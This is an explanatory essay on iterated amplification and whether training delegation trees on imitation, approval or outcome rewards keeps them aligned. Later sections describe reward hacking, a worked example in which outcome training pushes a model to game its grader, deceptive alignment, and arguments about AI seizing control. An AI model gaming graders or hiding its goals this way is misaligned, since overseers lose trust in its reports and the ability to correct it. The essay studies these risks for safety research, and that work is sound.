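# Why iterated amplification trained delegation on imitation and approval instead of outcomes, and whether its warning applies to today's orchestrators

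## What is iterated amplification, and how does it use delegation?

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training an AI system to do work that no person could do or check alone. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to several copies of the model in training, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. The model then learns to give that answer directly. The improved model can help the person answer a slightly harder question, and the cycle repeats. Paul Christiano and two colleagues at OpenAI published the first experiments in 2018.

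The method belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system. Recent work such as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) still describes it as a way to build a training signal for a hard question from answers to easier ones. Unusually, the model learns by imitating the person and the team of copies, or in some versions by seeking an overseer's approval for each step, without a reward based on the final outcome. Developers now build systems that delegate in much the same way and train some of them on outcome rewards, so it matters why the original designers avoided those rewards and whether their reasons still apply.

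### Tasks that nobody can mark

All training needs a signal of how well the model did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. For some tasks, such as playing Go, a program can compute it. For many others, a person can supply it, either by doing the task (labelling an image, steering a robot) or by judging the model's attempt. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, are what the paper calls "beyond human scale". One person can't do these tasks or take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's attempt.

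It is possible in principle to wait for long-term results, but in the paper's example, a choice between two designs for a public transit system, each new data point takes ten years to arrive. The usual way to avoid the delay is to use a proxy, a quick measurement that tends to correlate with what people care about. The paper also raises a safety concern about proxies. User-reported satisfaction may track long-term benefit to society quite well until a system optimises it hard, at which point the system may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

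Iterated amplification rests on two assumptions about people. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the paper, illustrates them with the example of defending a computer network. Someone who can't defend a whole network can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The same person can also do a very small piece of the job, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. If both assumptions hold, human judgements about small pieces can be combined into a training signal for the whole job.

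### Splitting up a question about iron tablets

Ought, a non-profit that set out to test whether this kind of splitting works, uses the term factored cognition for breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question, and up to 100 assistants who are as capable and motivated as you are. Each assistant also has only fifteen minutes of subjective time, but they run so fast that you see their answers immediately. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, there are 10,000 helpers two levels down. Each works for at most fifteen minutes, and most don't need to know the original question.

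A homelier case comes from Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay on ways of supervising AI systems. Somebody wants to know whether to take iron supplements, and reviews the scientific literature. Laid out as a tree, Ought's procedure looks like this:

- Should I take iron supplements?
  - What kind of iron, and what benefit am I hoping for?
  - Which papers might bear on that?
  - Is each paper usable?
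    - Does it address my question, or a close one, in people like me?
    - Is it a randomised controlled trial, or a meta-analysis of such trials?
    - Is its risk of bias low enough?
  - What do the papers that passed every check add up to?

If no paper passes, whoever is at the top relaxes the question and searches again. Ought concedes that this is far from a great process, but it shows the roles. The structure is a delegation tree, in which a task is split into subtasks, each subtask goes to a helper, and the helper may split it again. Today, the model that splits the task, writes the subtasks and combines the results is called the orchestrator, and a model instance that receives one subtask is called a subagent. Christiano and colleagues used neither word, but their scheme has both roles, with a person as the first orchestrator.

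A subagent can check one trial for bias without knowing that someone is deciding about iron tablets. It can also delegate parts of the check, such as finding out what the placebo was or how many participants kept taking the pills, and so become an orchestrator itself. Ought points out that splitting a task is also a subtask, so a system can do the splitting instead of its designer.

### The training loop

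Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X. Amplify(X) is their notation for the team, meaning H together with several copies of X. Training runs four processes side by side:

1. H answers sampled questions with help. Given a question Q, H writes a subquestion Q₁ and a copy of X answers it with A₁. H reads that and writes the next one. After a fixed number k of these exchanges H gives a final answer A, and the system stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
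2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict H's decisions: which subquestions H asks, and what answer H composes at the end.
3. H′ takes H's seat and, with X's help, answers many more questions. This yields a large set of pairs (Q, A).
4. X learns to predict A from Q alone.

Together, H and several copies of X can do more than one X, and this teamwork is the amplification. Distillation is training X to reproduce the team's answers by itself. H′ is there to save human labour. The authors expected it to need much less data than a model that learns whole tasks, because it only has to learn how to split questions and recombine answers. But it has to keep learning until the end, because H reacts to X's answers, which keep changing.

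For the iron question, training would go roughly like this. At first X answers at random and is no help, so H can answer only questions a person can answer alone, such as whether an abstract reports random assignment. X learns to answer those. H can then judge a trial's risk of bias by asking copies of X a few such questions, and X learns to make that judgement in one step. Next, H can get judgements on thirty trials from copies of X and synthesise the trials that pass. X learns to produce the synthesis too, and eventually answers the iron question itself without any helpers.

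In each round the team splits tasks only one level deep, but the depth grows over rounds because every copy of X already stands in for an earlier team. According to Christiano and colleagues, if all goes well, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) calls the idealised limit of this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a name Christiano coined. HCH is a massive tree of people who consult each other, and real training could reach it only with unlimited data, model size and time.

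Amplification works only if delegation helps at least somewhat, but even a small gain is enough. If ten copies together do 10% better than one copy, X still has something to learn. The authors also thought the copies would be easier to manage than human staff. The copies can work one after another if a task is hard to do in parallel, and they have no careers or conflicting preferences, since each is trained only to answer the question it gets.

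This loop uses no external score. That separates the scheme from its closest relative, Expert Iteration, the family of methods behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Expert Iteration also trains a network to reproduce the choices of a slower and stronger process built around the network itself, but in Go that process searches for winning moves, and the rules define winning. In iterated amplification, the objective is only implicit in how H coordinates the copies. For example, whether three small trials with clean methods outweigh a large sloppy one is partly a matter of fact and partly a value judgement, and X learns H's way of settling it while learning to read trials. The design therefore needs H (or H′) to define a good answer.

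Christiano and colleagues write that the tree's hierarchical decomposition is "discarded as an artifact of training" and that the finished model will generally not follow it. They counted this as an advantage, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than solving it as a whole. But it also means that while H′ imitates the person's steps, X imitates only the answers those steps lead to, and may reach them by shortcuts that no person demonstrated.

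### What the 2018 experiments tested

The authors tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks. In each, X received a large set of facts, such as the edges of a graph, and answered questions about them. A hand-coded algorithm stood in for H. It never saw all the facts at once, but it could ask primitive questions about single facts and immediately get correct answers.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Times H was consulted |
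|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after n applications of a permutation? | Go half the way, then half again | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, evaluate the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the component that contains x? | Find a vertex on the way to the labelled one, ask again from there | 20,000 |
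| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Find the first vertex on the path, ask for the distance from there, add one | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0 and with 1, add the two results | 10,000 |

Permutation powering shows the bootstrapping most clearly. To find where x lands after twenty applications of a permutation, H asks X where it lands after ten, receives y, and asks X where y lands after another ten. For an odd number, H adds a single step, which it can look up. H can work out two or three applications using only primitive questions, without X's help. Once X has learned those, H can use X to handle four to seven applications, then eight to fifteen, and five such stages cover every case up to 63. H and X together are slightly less accurate at each new depth than X is one level below,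 because several of X's subanswers must all be right.

The benchmark was a model trained on the true answers by ordinary supervised learning. Iterated amplification solved all five tasks with what the authors call at worst a modest slowdown, and with about twice the computation per question. They had hoped only to match supervised learning with less information, and they did. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the task, or roughly a thousandth as many.

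That ratio probably overstates how well the method works. Splitting the task into half and then half again takes one line of algebra, so H′ had very little to learn. The paper expects realistic tasks to need far more demonstrations, and suggests that modelling a human H might take a high-quality language model. It still expects the general pattern to hold, and argues that splitting a task is always easier than solving it without X's help.

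They also said plainly that, because an algorithm replaced the person, the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model can learn the messy decompositions people would come up with. The tasks all had computable answers, which made the results easy to check, but the work was motivated by questions whose answers are hard to check. The training questions also had to include every subquestion the team might ask, as well as the questions people wanted answered. For the toy tasks, one distribution of questions covered both. For the question about iron supplements, somebody would have to make sure that X also practises on questions about placebos and dropout rates.

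Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought later tested decomposition on real text in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), using questions about published trials like those on the lower branches of the iron tree. They started with a crude split (find the relevant section, then extract the answer), looked at where it failed, and split the failing step further, for instance by first listing a paper's experiments and then asking whether each used a placebo. Accuracy at describing the placebo rose from 25% to 65% on papers held out for testing, and accuracy at evaluating whether participants adhered to the treatment rose from 53% to 70%. So people can write decompositions that help on messy material, at least with the models of that time. But the developers had the correct answers whenever they revised a split, and they did not train a model on the combined results. This left untested the case iterated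 amplification was meant for, in which no correct answers exist.

Eight years after the original paper, the assumption that tasks can be usefully split is still unproven in general. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that subtasks can lose context or be under-specified, and it lists identifying which tasks can be usefully split as an open problem. Researchers build on the idea anyway. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which credits Christiano's work as an inspiration, an agent leads a user through a tree of small choices and rankings so that a non-expert can direct a complex task without a full view of it.

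### Three training signals, and the algorithms that apply them

The model in a delegation tree can be trained on different kinds of signals. Suppose it is working on the iron question and has to decide which of forty papers to throw out.

With imitation, the model is trained on a record of what the overseer, or the amplified team, did in the same position. If the team kept six particular papers, training makes the model more likely to keep those six. With approval, the model proposes excluding a paper, and the overseer scores how good that looks at that moment, perhaps after asking copies of the model to read the paper. Later events don't change the score. With outcome reward, the whole tree runs to the end and the final result receives a score, say for agreement with an expert review that appeared later. Training then applies that score to every step, including the search, the exclusion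 of a paper and the synthesis.

Hubinger calls the method imitative amplification when the model learns to imitate the amplified team, and approval-based amplification when it learns to maximise the team's approval. Reppert and colleagues class both as process supervision, which means training on judgements of the steps taken rather than the final result. Process and outcome supervision are hard to distinguish when there is just one step. If a model writes one short answer and a person rates it, the rated output is also the outcome, and Reppert and colleagues observed that most language-model training up to then had been of this kind. The two signals differ once a system takes many steps or acts on something beyond the text it writes.

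It is easy to confuse these signals with the algorithms that apply them, above all to equate outcome reward with reinforcement learning. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, wrote out the update that a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, REINFORCE, would make in an approval-based version. The model samples an answer *a* to a question *q*, and training shifts the model's parameters in the direction

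score(*a*) × ∇ log *p*(*a* | *q*),

where *p*(*a* | *q*) is the probability the model gives to that answer and ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the parameters. The larger the score, the harder the update pushes that answer's probability up. In William_S's version the score is the amplified overseer's reply to the question "How good is this answer?" Put the final result of a long task in the same slot, apply the update to every step on the way, and the same algorithm trains on outcomes. The formula is indifferent to where the number comes from. Christiano and colleagues used supervised learning in all their experiments, but they suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the amplified team and train X to maximise it.

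## Why was training on imitation or approval expected to keep a delegation tree aligned?

Each round of training makes the delegation tree larger, and it soon becomes too large for any person to review in full. Christiano argued by induction that such a tree could still be trusted. If the first overseer is aligned, and neither delegation nor training spoils that, the system stays aligned after every later round. An aligned system here is one that tries to do what the people it serves want, even if it sometimes fails. Imitation and approval matter at the training step, because the training method affects whether the new model picks up aims that its teachers never had.

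### The induction and what its premises need

Call the untrained model X₀ and the model after *n* rounds Xₙ. Amplify(Xₙ) is the team of H and several copies of Xₙ. The argument has three premises:

1. The overseer H is aligned.
2. If H and Xₙ are aligned, the team Amplify(Xₙ) is aligned.
3. If the team Amplify(Xₙ) is aligned, the model Xₙ₊₁ that learns from it is aligned.

It follows that every model and team is aligned, however many rounds there are. The first team is effectively just H, because X₀ can't help yet. H is aligned, so X₁ is aligned, which makes H with copies of X₁ an aligned team, and so on.

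Ajeya Cotra's summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, lists the last two premises among the properties the scheme seems to need. It adds a condition about capability, that at least some people can solve any solvable problem if given unlimited time and memory and assistants about as intelligent as themselves. If that is false, the tree might stay aligned but stop improving.

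The premise about H requires H to be decent and to stay sensible while answering questions that get stranger every round. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano worries that very long reflection might change what an overseer cares about, or convince them they are living in a simulation. He thinks a few hours at a desk under normal conditions is much safer because it resembles ordinary life.

For the induction to work, an aligned model must act as H would want and, as a member of the team that trains the next model, help make that model aligned in the same sense. Good behaviour alone is not enough, because a model that can only check whether an abstract reports random assignment has few chances to do harm, and its behaviour is weak evidence about its successor ten rounds later. Strengthening a definition like this is normal in proofs by induction, but the stronger property is much harder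 to check than good behaviour.

Small failure rates can also compound over many rounds. If each round preserves alignment with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, a hundred rounds all succeed about 90% of the time and a thousand rounds about 37% of the time. Smaller steps make each new model easier to judge, but they require more rounds. Errors can also spread within a team. Suppose one answer in a million is harmful, each team consults ten copies, and a single harmful answer can spoil the result. The error rate could then grow tenfold per round and reach 100% after six rounds. One remedy is to ask several copies and take the majority answer. If eleven copies are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right almost 99% of the time. But copies of the same model have identical weights, so they will often make the same mistake.

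The training signal matters most for the premise about distillation. Cotra's summary orders training methods from broad to narrow. In broad reinforcement learning, people reward the model for the eventual consequences of its actions, however it achieves them. This can produce abilities no human has, but the behaviour that scores highest on a nearly correct reward can still be disastrous. Narrow methods train the model to copy an expert, or reward it frequently for how reasonable each choice looks. They keep the model close to known human behaviour, which lowers the risk without removing it, but also limits what the model can do.

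Iterated amplification was meant to get past that limit by keeping every training step narrow and getting new ability from delegation. In the summary's example of a personal assistant, one copy finds a time for a recurring meeting, another orders the client's lunch, and a third balances the client's budget. Each copy acts as a human assistant would, and the hope is that the team stays aligned while doing more than a single assistant could.

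### Choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

*Approval directed agents* describes a person, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

*a*\* = argmaxₐ *V*(*a*), where *V*(*a*) = E[Hugh's rating of *a* after long consideration].

Argmax picks the action with the largest value, and E is the average over everything Arthur is unsure about, including Hugh's opinion. A goal-directed agent would maximise E[*U*(outcome of *a*)], where *U* scores states of the world. In chess, a goal-directed agent looks for winning moves, while Arthur looks for moves that Hugh would think are good.

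Arthur therefore acts only on what looks good to both of them, and the weaker of the two sets the limit on quality. Arthur is still useful to Hugh because he predicts Hugh's ratings. Hugh doesn't have to rate most actions in reality, so one Hugh can oversee many agents. The imagined Hugh can also think for longer than would be practical for a real decision, rate very small decisions, such as which branch of a chess game to explore next, and use computers and assistants. If the assistants are copies of Arthur, the amplified team does the rating instead of Hugh alone, and each round of amplification can raise the limit that his own ability would otherwise set.

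Judging actions also takes less knowledge than judging outcomes. In a follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To train it to choose well, the overseer only needs to know which box is more likely to contain the diamond given what the AI knows, not where the diamond is. Scoring whole futures might require judging societies as alien to us as ours would be to the first farmers. Because judging actions demands so much less of the overseer, people can carry out the reflection with AI help and use the results as training data.

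Even so, the overseer needs to know everything relevant that the agent knows, which is hard. Someone who sees only a finished painting can't tell whether it is original if the painter copied a work the viewer has never seen. Similarly, an overseer who sees only a helper's report of a low risk of bias can't tell whether the helper read the whole trial or just the abstract. In *Abstract approval-direction*, a key open question is whether AI assistants can help people understand everything their AI systems understand.

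Hugh also has to choose his ratings carefully. In one example, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to the other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh should reward the best choice given the available information and make the ratings reflect the stakes. If a fatal crossing loses 1,000 points and needless caution loses 1, driving has an expected loss of 10 and waiting a loss of 0.99, so Arthur waits. Hugh still considers consequences, but they affect Arthur's choice only through the ratings.

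Christiano expected this design to fail gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur's work becomes careless too, and people will probably notice quickly, unless Hugh happens to approve of actions that hide the problem. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal is worse, because it has a reason to hide the error from people who would stop it from reaching that goal. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expected, some of that intelligence goes to waste. An approval-directed agent should also accept being switched off, because if people clearly want it to stop, they will rate stopping highest, even if the agent believes it could serve them better by continuing.

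I find the argument about carelessness convincing only for an agent that doesn't search for actions Hugh would rate highly by mistake.

 

To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to make internal decisions, such as which calculation to run next, and it might make them in pursuit of a goal. Christiano proposes making these decisions approval-directed too, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly. An agent built like this shouldn't look for flaws in Hugh's judgement, because Hugh wouldn't approve of that. The agent can't consult Hugh before moving each number between registers, so at that level it follows simple rules set by its designers or by earlier approved decisions.

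*Abstract approval-direction* considers two options. Every internal decision can be made to win approval for the final action, *V*(*a*), or each internal decision *i* can be rated directly by its own function, *Vᵢ*. Christiano prefers separate functions where they are feasible, though he doesn't think the single function is dangerous, since little can go irreversibly wrong during one action. In a delegation tree, separate functions would rate each helper's step by itself. A single function would give every helper the finished answer's rating, which gets closer to outcome reward as the tree gets longer.

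Christiano thought the most important follow-up question was probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent without internal goals. He first doubted that a black-box search, which tests candidate agents only by their behaviour, could produce one. Agents that maximise reported approval in tests need not do so elsewhere, just as evolution did not make people reliably maximise their number of offspring. He later withdrew that conclusion and came to think that such a search, including gradient descent, could probably produce one. This matters because modern models are trained by gradient descent.

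### Leaving foresight to the overseer

The benefits of many good decisions come late. Excluding a badly run trial from the iron review, for example, might matter only when somebody acts on the answer, perhaps a year later. Christiano's solution is to have the overseer predict what an action will lead to, judge how good that would be, and give the action a single score, *R*(*a*). Training credits the action only with that score. If the overseer expects the trial to distort the review, it can give the decision to exclude it a high score immediately.

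Myopic training credits each action only with its own immediate score. The agent can still behave as if it had foresight, because the overseer's forecasts shape its scores, but training gives it no reward for steering later events.

A discussion under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* shows why the word "only" matters. The summary describes a narrow form of reinforcement learning in which the agent gets a reward for each reasonable choice but maximises the sum of its future rewards. One reader asked whether such an agent would create situations in which it could look especially reasonable, like a villain who causes a public threat in order to be seen defeating it. A reply suggested rewarding each step with the change in how good the situation looks to a person, *V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ), where *s*ₜ is the situation at step *t*. But another comment pointed out that these changes add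 up:

Σ [*V*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *V*(*s*ₜ)] = *V*(final situation) − *V*(first situation).

The agent can't change the first situation, so it maximises the value of the last one, and the design rewards outcomes again. The defence was that this is fine over short time horizons. Frequent rewards therefore don't make training narrow if the agent can collect them over a long period.

Forecasts are also noisy. Suppose an overseer scores the likely quality of the iron review at 70 with a certain paper and 71 without it, and either number could be off by ten. The agent learns almost nothing from that difference. Comparing two actions directly is often easier, using a function *C*(*a*, *a*′) that is positive if *a* is better and changes sign when the actions swap places. Two agents can then compete by proposing actions, and at equilibrium neither proposes anything clearly worse than an alternative it could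 have thought of.

The overseer may also let an action run and look at its short-term effects before scoring it. This improves the overseer's forecast, but the score then depends partly on outcomes, so approval and outcome reward are less distinct than their definitions imply. An agent trained on forecasts will be no better at long-term planning than whoever makes them. Amplification is also supposed to help with this, by combining many short pieces of reasoning into a longer forecast.

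### A target that is safe to hit

With imitation, the overseer doesn't need to score anything, and stronger optimization brings the model closer to behaving like a person or a team that includes one. With outcome reward, stronger optimization moves the model toward whatever scores best, which may be something no person has ever done.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen and Hutter, applies this idea to the worst case. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well, so it is unlikely to seize control and let everyone die. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learners and other long-term planning agents, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

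A comment under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* extends the idea to the whole scheme. Suppose the first model, X₀, is a rock, and each later model imitates a team of one person and two copies of the previous model. Then X₁ imitates one person, X₂ imitates a group of three, and Xₙ imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1. After twenty rounds, the model imitates a group of 1,048,575 people. The commenter considers this scheme safe because imitation is safe, but considers it unsafe to train the model to maximise rewards given by the team.

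This supports the premise about distillation, but leaves three gaps. First, Cohen and Hutter argue from what individual humans have done, and nobody has observed a million people cooperating in this way. Second, their claim is about avoiding extinction, which is a much lower bar than alignment. For example, people sometimes skim an abstract and claim to have read the paper, and a faithful imitator will do the same. Third, the argument requires the model to imitate H well in the right respects. A slightly less intelligent version of H is probably as well-meaning as H, but a model that passes for H under inspection could differ in any way the inspection misses. For this reason, Christiano doesn't rely on perfect imitation. He also wants overseers who can see into a model's reasoning, and training methods that search for its worst behaviour.

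### Does an imitator acquire its expert's goals?

Experts pursue goals, so an imitator may have to learn to pursue them too. Suppose H has demonstrated hundreds of decisions about drug trials, and the model must now predict H's choice in a kind of study that H never handled. It seems to need to work out what H is trying to learn and which choice would serve that purpose. The better it generalises, the more its computation looks like pursuing the goal itself. It might also keep pursuing that goal after H has moved on to another, unless it has learned how H changes goals.

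One reply is that greater capability makes a person better at achieving their own goals, but makes an imitator better at predicting the person it imitates. So the imitator may reason about goals, but it should pursue them only as far as that person would.

More alarmingly, something inside the imitator could start to act for its own ends. Cohen and Hutter rebut six arguments for catastrophe, most of which involve a process of this kind. The one closest to the objection about experts comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. He argues that a model that can simulate people working out how to reach their ends must contain the ability to do so, and that this ability will discover that controlling humans is the best way to reach most ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that human planning is "a bit lazy", so predicting it doesn't require an optimal planner. They add that a planning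 routine only outputs a plan. If the model works out which emails somebody would send to get computers manufactured, those emails aren't sent unless something else sends them.

David Krueger argues that "achieve this optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this as a human would", so a model might learn the simpler one. The reply is that a model has to fit all its data, and it would be odd for it to predict human behaviour in most situations but perfect optimisation in a few, especially as no human has ever taken over the world to make sure they finished a task.

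Yudkowsky also argues that good prediction may require part of the model to decide what to think about, and that this part might seek resources in the outside world to improve its predictions. Cohen and Hutter respond that nothing in that part's experience has shown its choices affecting anything outside the computation. A picture of the world in which its choices affect only the computation is simpler and explains that experience equally well, and it gives no basis for seeking outside resources.

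They also respond to two more exotic arguments. Christiano once suggested that a predictor might give serious weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, and that those beings could insert harmful "mistakes". Cohen and Hutter think the predictor would give more weight to a simpler hypothesis that produces the same data without the beings. The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a model that comes to believe it is a character in a story about an AI taking over the world. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an accurate continuation of the story wouldn't contain a plan that works.

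The last argument is about deceptive alignment, in which part of the model has its own goal, imitates people well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has no particular reason to believe the world will continue after the next training update. They add that the model must also contain a component that predicts human behaviour, and that during training the deceptive part can do nothing useful except approve that component's output. Doing so takes no intelligence, so training should repurpose or erode the deceptive part. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the model's architecture and gets more complicated if the two parts share weights.

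These replies make the step from "it reasons about goals" to "it will seize control" look much weaker, but some of them fit iterated amplification less well than ordinary imitation. Cohen and Hutter assume that the model never observes its own outputs affecting the world. In iterated amplification, H reads the model's answers and uses them to choose the next question, so the training data contain traces of the model's influence on a person. This weakens the case that a deceptive part couldn't learn about its influence, though it doesn't show that such a part would form.

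### The premise that remains unproven

Even if distillation copies the team perfectly, the team has to be aligned. Christiano warned in *Approval directed agents* that an agent made of approval-directed parts is not the same as an approval-directed agent. Hugh may approve of every part's decision while the whole does something too subtle for him to understand. Christiano called this a feature, and it has to be possible if the tree is to exceed Hugh's abilities, but it also means that the tree as a whole may do something nobody approved.

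A delegation tree can be misaligned even if every helper in it is aligned. A thousand kind and honest people could follow written instructions to carry out a computation that none of them understands, and their kindness would have no effect on whether it designed a vaccine or a poison. Delegation can produce a milder version of this problem. Suppose the person at the top of the iron tree wants to know whether iron reduces fatigue. A helper turns this into a request for as many reports of reduced fatigue as possible, and the helpers below collect them, counting one trial three times because it appeared in three papers. Every helper was trying to be useful, but together they maximised the number of favourable reports instead of answering the question.

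Christiano agrees that a team of aligned members is not necessarily aligned. He argues that misalignment arises when some process in the system optimises for something people don't want. If no member runs such a process, and their way of working together doesn't create one, the team should remain aligned. This leaves open whether a team can become far more capable than its members without accidentally creating such a process. A large enough team might, for example, end up searching for whatever answers its members are most willing to accept.

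Nobody has shown that a team of copies will preserve H's intentions. Cotra's summary presents this only as a hope, based on each copy continuing to act as a human assistant would. The 2018 experiments couldn't test it because their stand-in for H had no intentions to preserve.

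## Why was optimizing the same tree on outcomes expected to break it?

A developer can take the delegation tree that Christiano described, with the same model in every position and the same way of splitting the task, and train every step on how the final answer turns out. Christiano and the researchers at Ought expected this to go wrong. They had three separate reasons, which are easy to run together:

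- A measurable outcome is only a proxy for what people want, and strong optimization finds ways to score well on it without doing the task.
- Training all the parts together on one final score changes what they do, so a step may stop doing what its label says.
- Credit that flows from a later result back to earlier steps teaches a model to plan across those steps, even if nobody asked it to plan.

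Any of these can hold without the others. Chess has a perfect measure of winning, so there is no faulty proxy to exploit, but the parts of a chess program can still lose their meaning. A system can also plan ahead towards a bad measure even if every part of it is readable.

### Process, outcome and the systems in between

Stuhlmüller and Byun, writing for Ought in 2022, placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from process supervision of steps that people understand to training that optimizes the whole system on its final results. They expected most systems to end up somewhere in the middle.

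Working without outcomes is less exotic than it sounds. In their example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and its modules were well understood too. Nobody had a record of similar telescopes to go by. For machine learning, Ought gives three tasks that a developer could approach from either end:

| Task | Outcome | Process | In between |
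|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Adjust the whole retriever until users rate its documents highly | Split "Is this result trustworthy?" into smaller questions, such as whether the author is an expert, and train a model on each | Keep the split, but fit a few weights to user ratings |
| Question answering | Learn to go straight from question to answer | Train separate models to write search queries, pick out extracts and summarise, each on human demonstrations or feedback | Keep the steps, but learn whichever queries lead to highly rated answers |
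| Business advice | Learn from returns which trades, product launches and hires paid off | Imitate decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor with AI tools | Imitate such decisions, but let predicted long-term metrics choose between near-equals |

The middle version of question answering is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web before it answered. It still followed steps that anyone could recognise, but it didn't imitate the queries a person would type, because training favoured queries that led to well-rated answers.

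Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that every neural network is partly outcome-based, since each layer uses whatever numbers make the whole network work. Their spectrum applies to pieces large enough for a person to name and check, such as a node in a delegation tree.

### Scoring well without doing the task

Nobody knows how to write down a long-term objective like "don't cause side effects we would dislike if we understood them". Developers therefore use proxies, which don't fully separate what is good from what seems good. Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that as systems get smarter, they put more and more effort into raising their scores on those proxies. If compromising a sensor or corrupting an institution is the easier way to raise a score, some system will eventually do it.

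An overseer may also be unable to tell when this has happened. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that the move was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Where the reward might be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score could be either a discovery or an exploit.

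Approval is also an imperfect proxy, because an overseer can rate a bad step highly. Farquhar and colleagues call this single-step reward hacking. In multi-step reward hacking, the model gets a high score by following a bad strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Myopic training on approval is meant to prevent the multi-step kind and does nothing about the single-step kind. The argument against training on outcomes is therefore that a person who looks at a single step is harder to fool than a grader who looks only at the end, although both can be fooled.

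### The iron question with numbers

Suppose the model at the top of the iron tree can choose between two plans. Under Plan H, the honest one, it checks each trial and synthesises those that pass. Under Plan G, it works out what answer the grader probably expects and collects sources that match. The numbers below are illustrative.

The grader compares the final answer with an expert review. It passes plan G 80% of the time and plan H 70% of the time. H passes less often because its honest checking sometimes reaches conclusions that aren't in the review. An overseer who rates the plans before anyone carries them out gives G 0.2 and H 0.9. People who do the task themselves choose G 5% of the time.

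Let *p* be the probability that the model picks G, and let θ = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) be the log-odds of G, which training adjusts. The model starts from even odds, so *p* = 0.5 and θ = 0. The REINFORCE update multiplies the score by a gradient, which is 1 − *p* if the model picked G and −*p* if it picked H. At even odds, the gradient is +0.5 for G and −0.5 for H.

| Signal | Update after picking G | Update after picking H | Average update |
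|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35 | +0.025 |
| Approval | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45 | −0.175 |

The model picks each plan half the time, so the last column is the plain average of the two before it. For any *p*, the average update is

*p*(1 − *p*) × (score of G − score of H).

The average update never changes sign, so training on outcomes keeps pushing the model towards G, and training on approval keeps pushing it towards H. With a step size of 1, average updates on approval cut the probability of G from 50% to 10% in about 19 steps, while average updates on outcomes raise it from 50% to 90% in about 130. The outcome signal is weaker because the grader favors G, the wrong plan, by only ten points, but with enough training the model still comes to prefer it.

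Imitation uses no score. It maximises the average log-probability of what people did, 0.05 log *p* + 0.95 log(1 − *p*). The derivative with respect to θ is

0.05(1 − *p*) − 0.95*p* = 0.05 − *p*.

At *p* = 0.5 that is −0.45, and it reaches zero at *p* = 0.05. The imitator therefore settles at cutting corners 5% of the time, as often as the people it learned from, and more training doesn't raise that rate.

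These results depend on the numbers chosen. If the grader passed G only 60% of the time, the outcome update would be −0.025 and would favour honest work too. If a careful write-up led the overseer to rate plan G 0.95, the approval update would be +0.0125 and would favour G. The arithmetic doesn't show whether overseers rate plans more accurately than graders score results, but it does show that even a small error in a signal can train the wrong plan if it puts the plans in the wrong order.

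### A step that no longer does what its label says

Ought's main example of lost meaning is MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi without built-in rules. MuZero has three networks. A representation network turns observations into an internal state, a dynamics network predicts the next state after an action, and a prediction network estimates how good a state is and which moves to consider. Training adjusts all three together so that the chain as a whole gives useful predictions. It doesn't require the internal state to describe a board, even though the name "dynamics network" suggests a model of the game.

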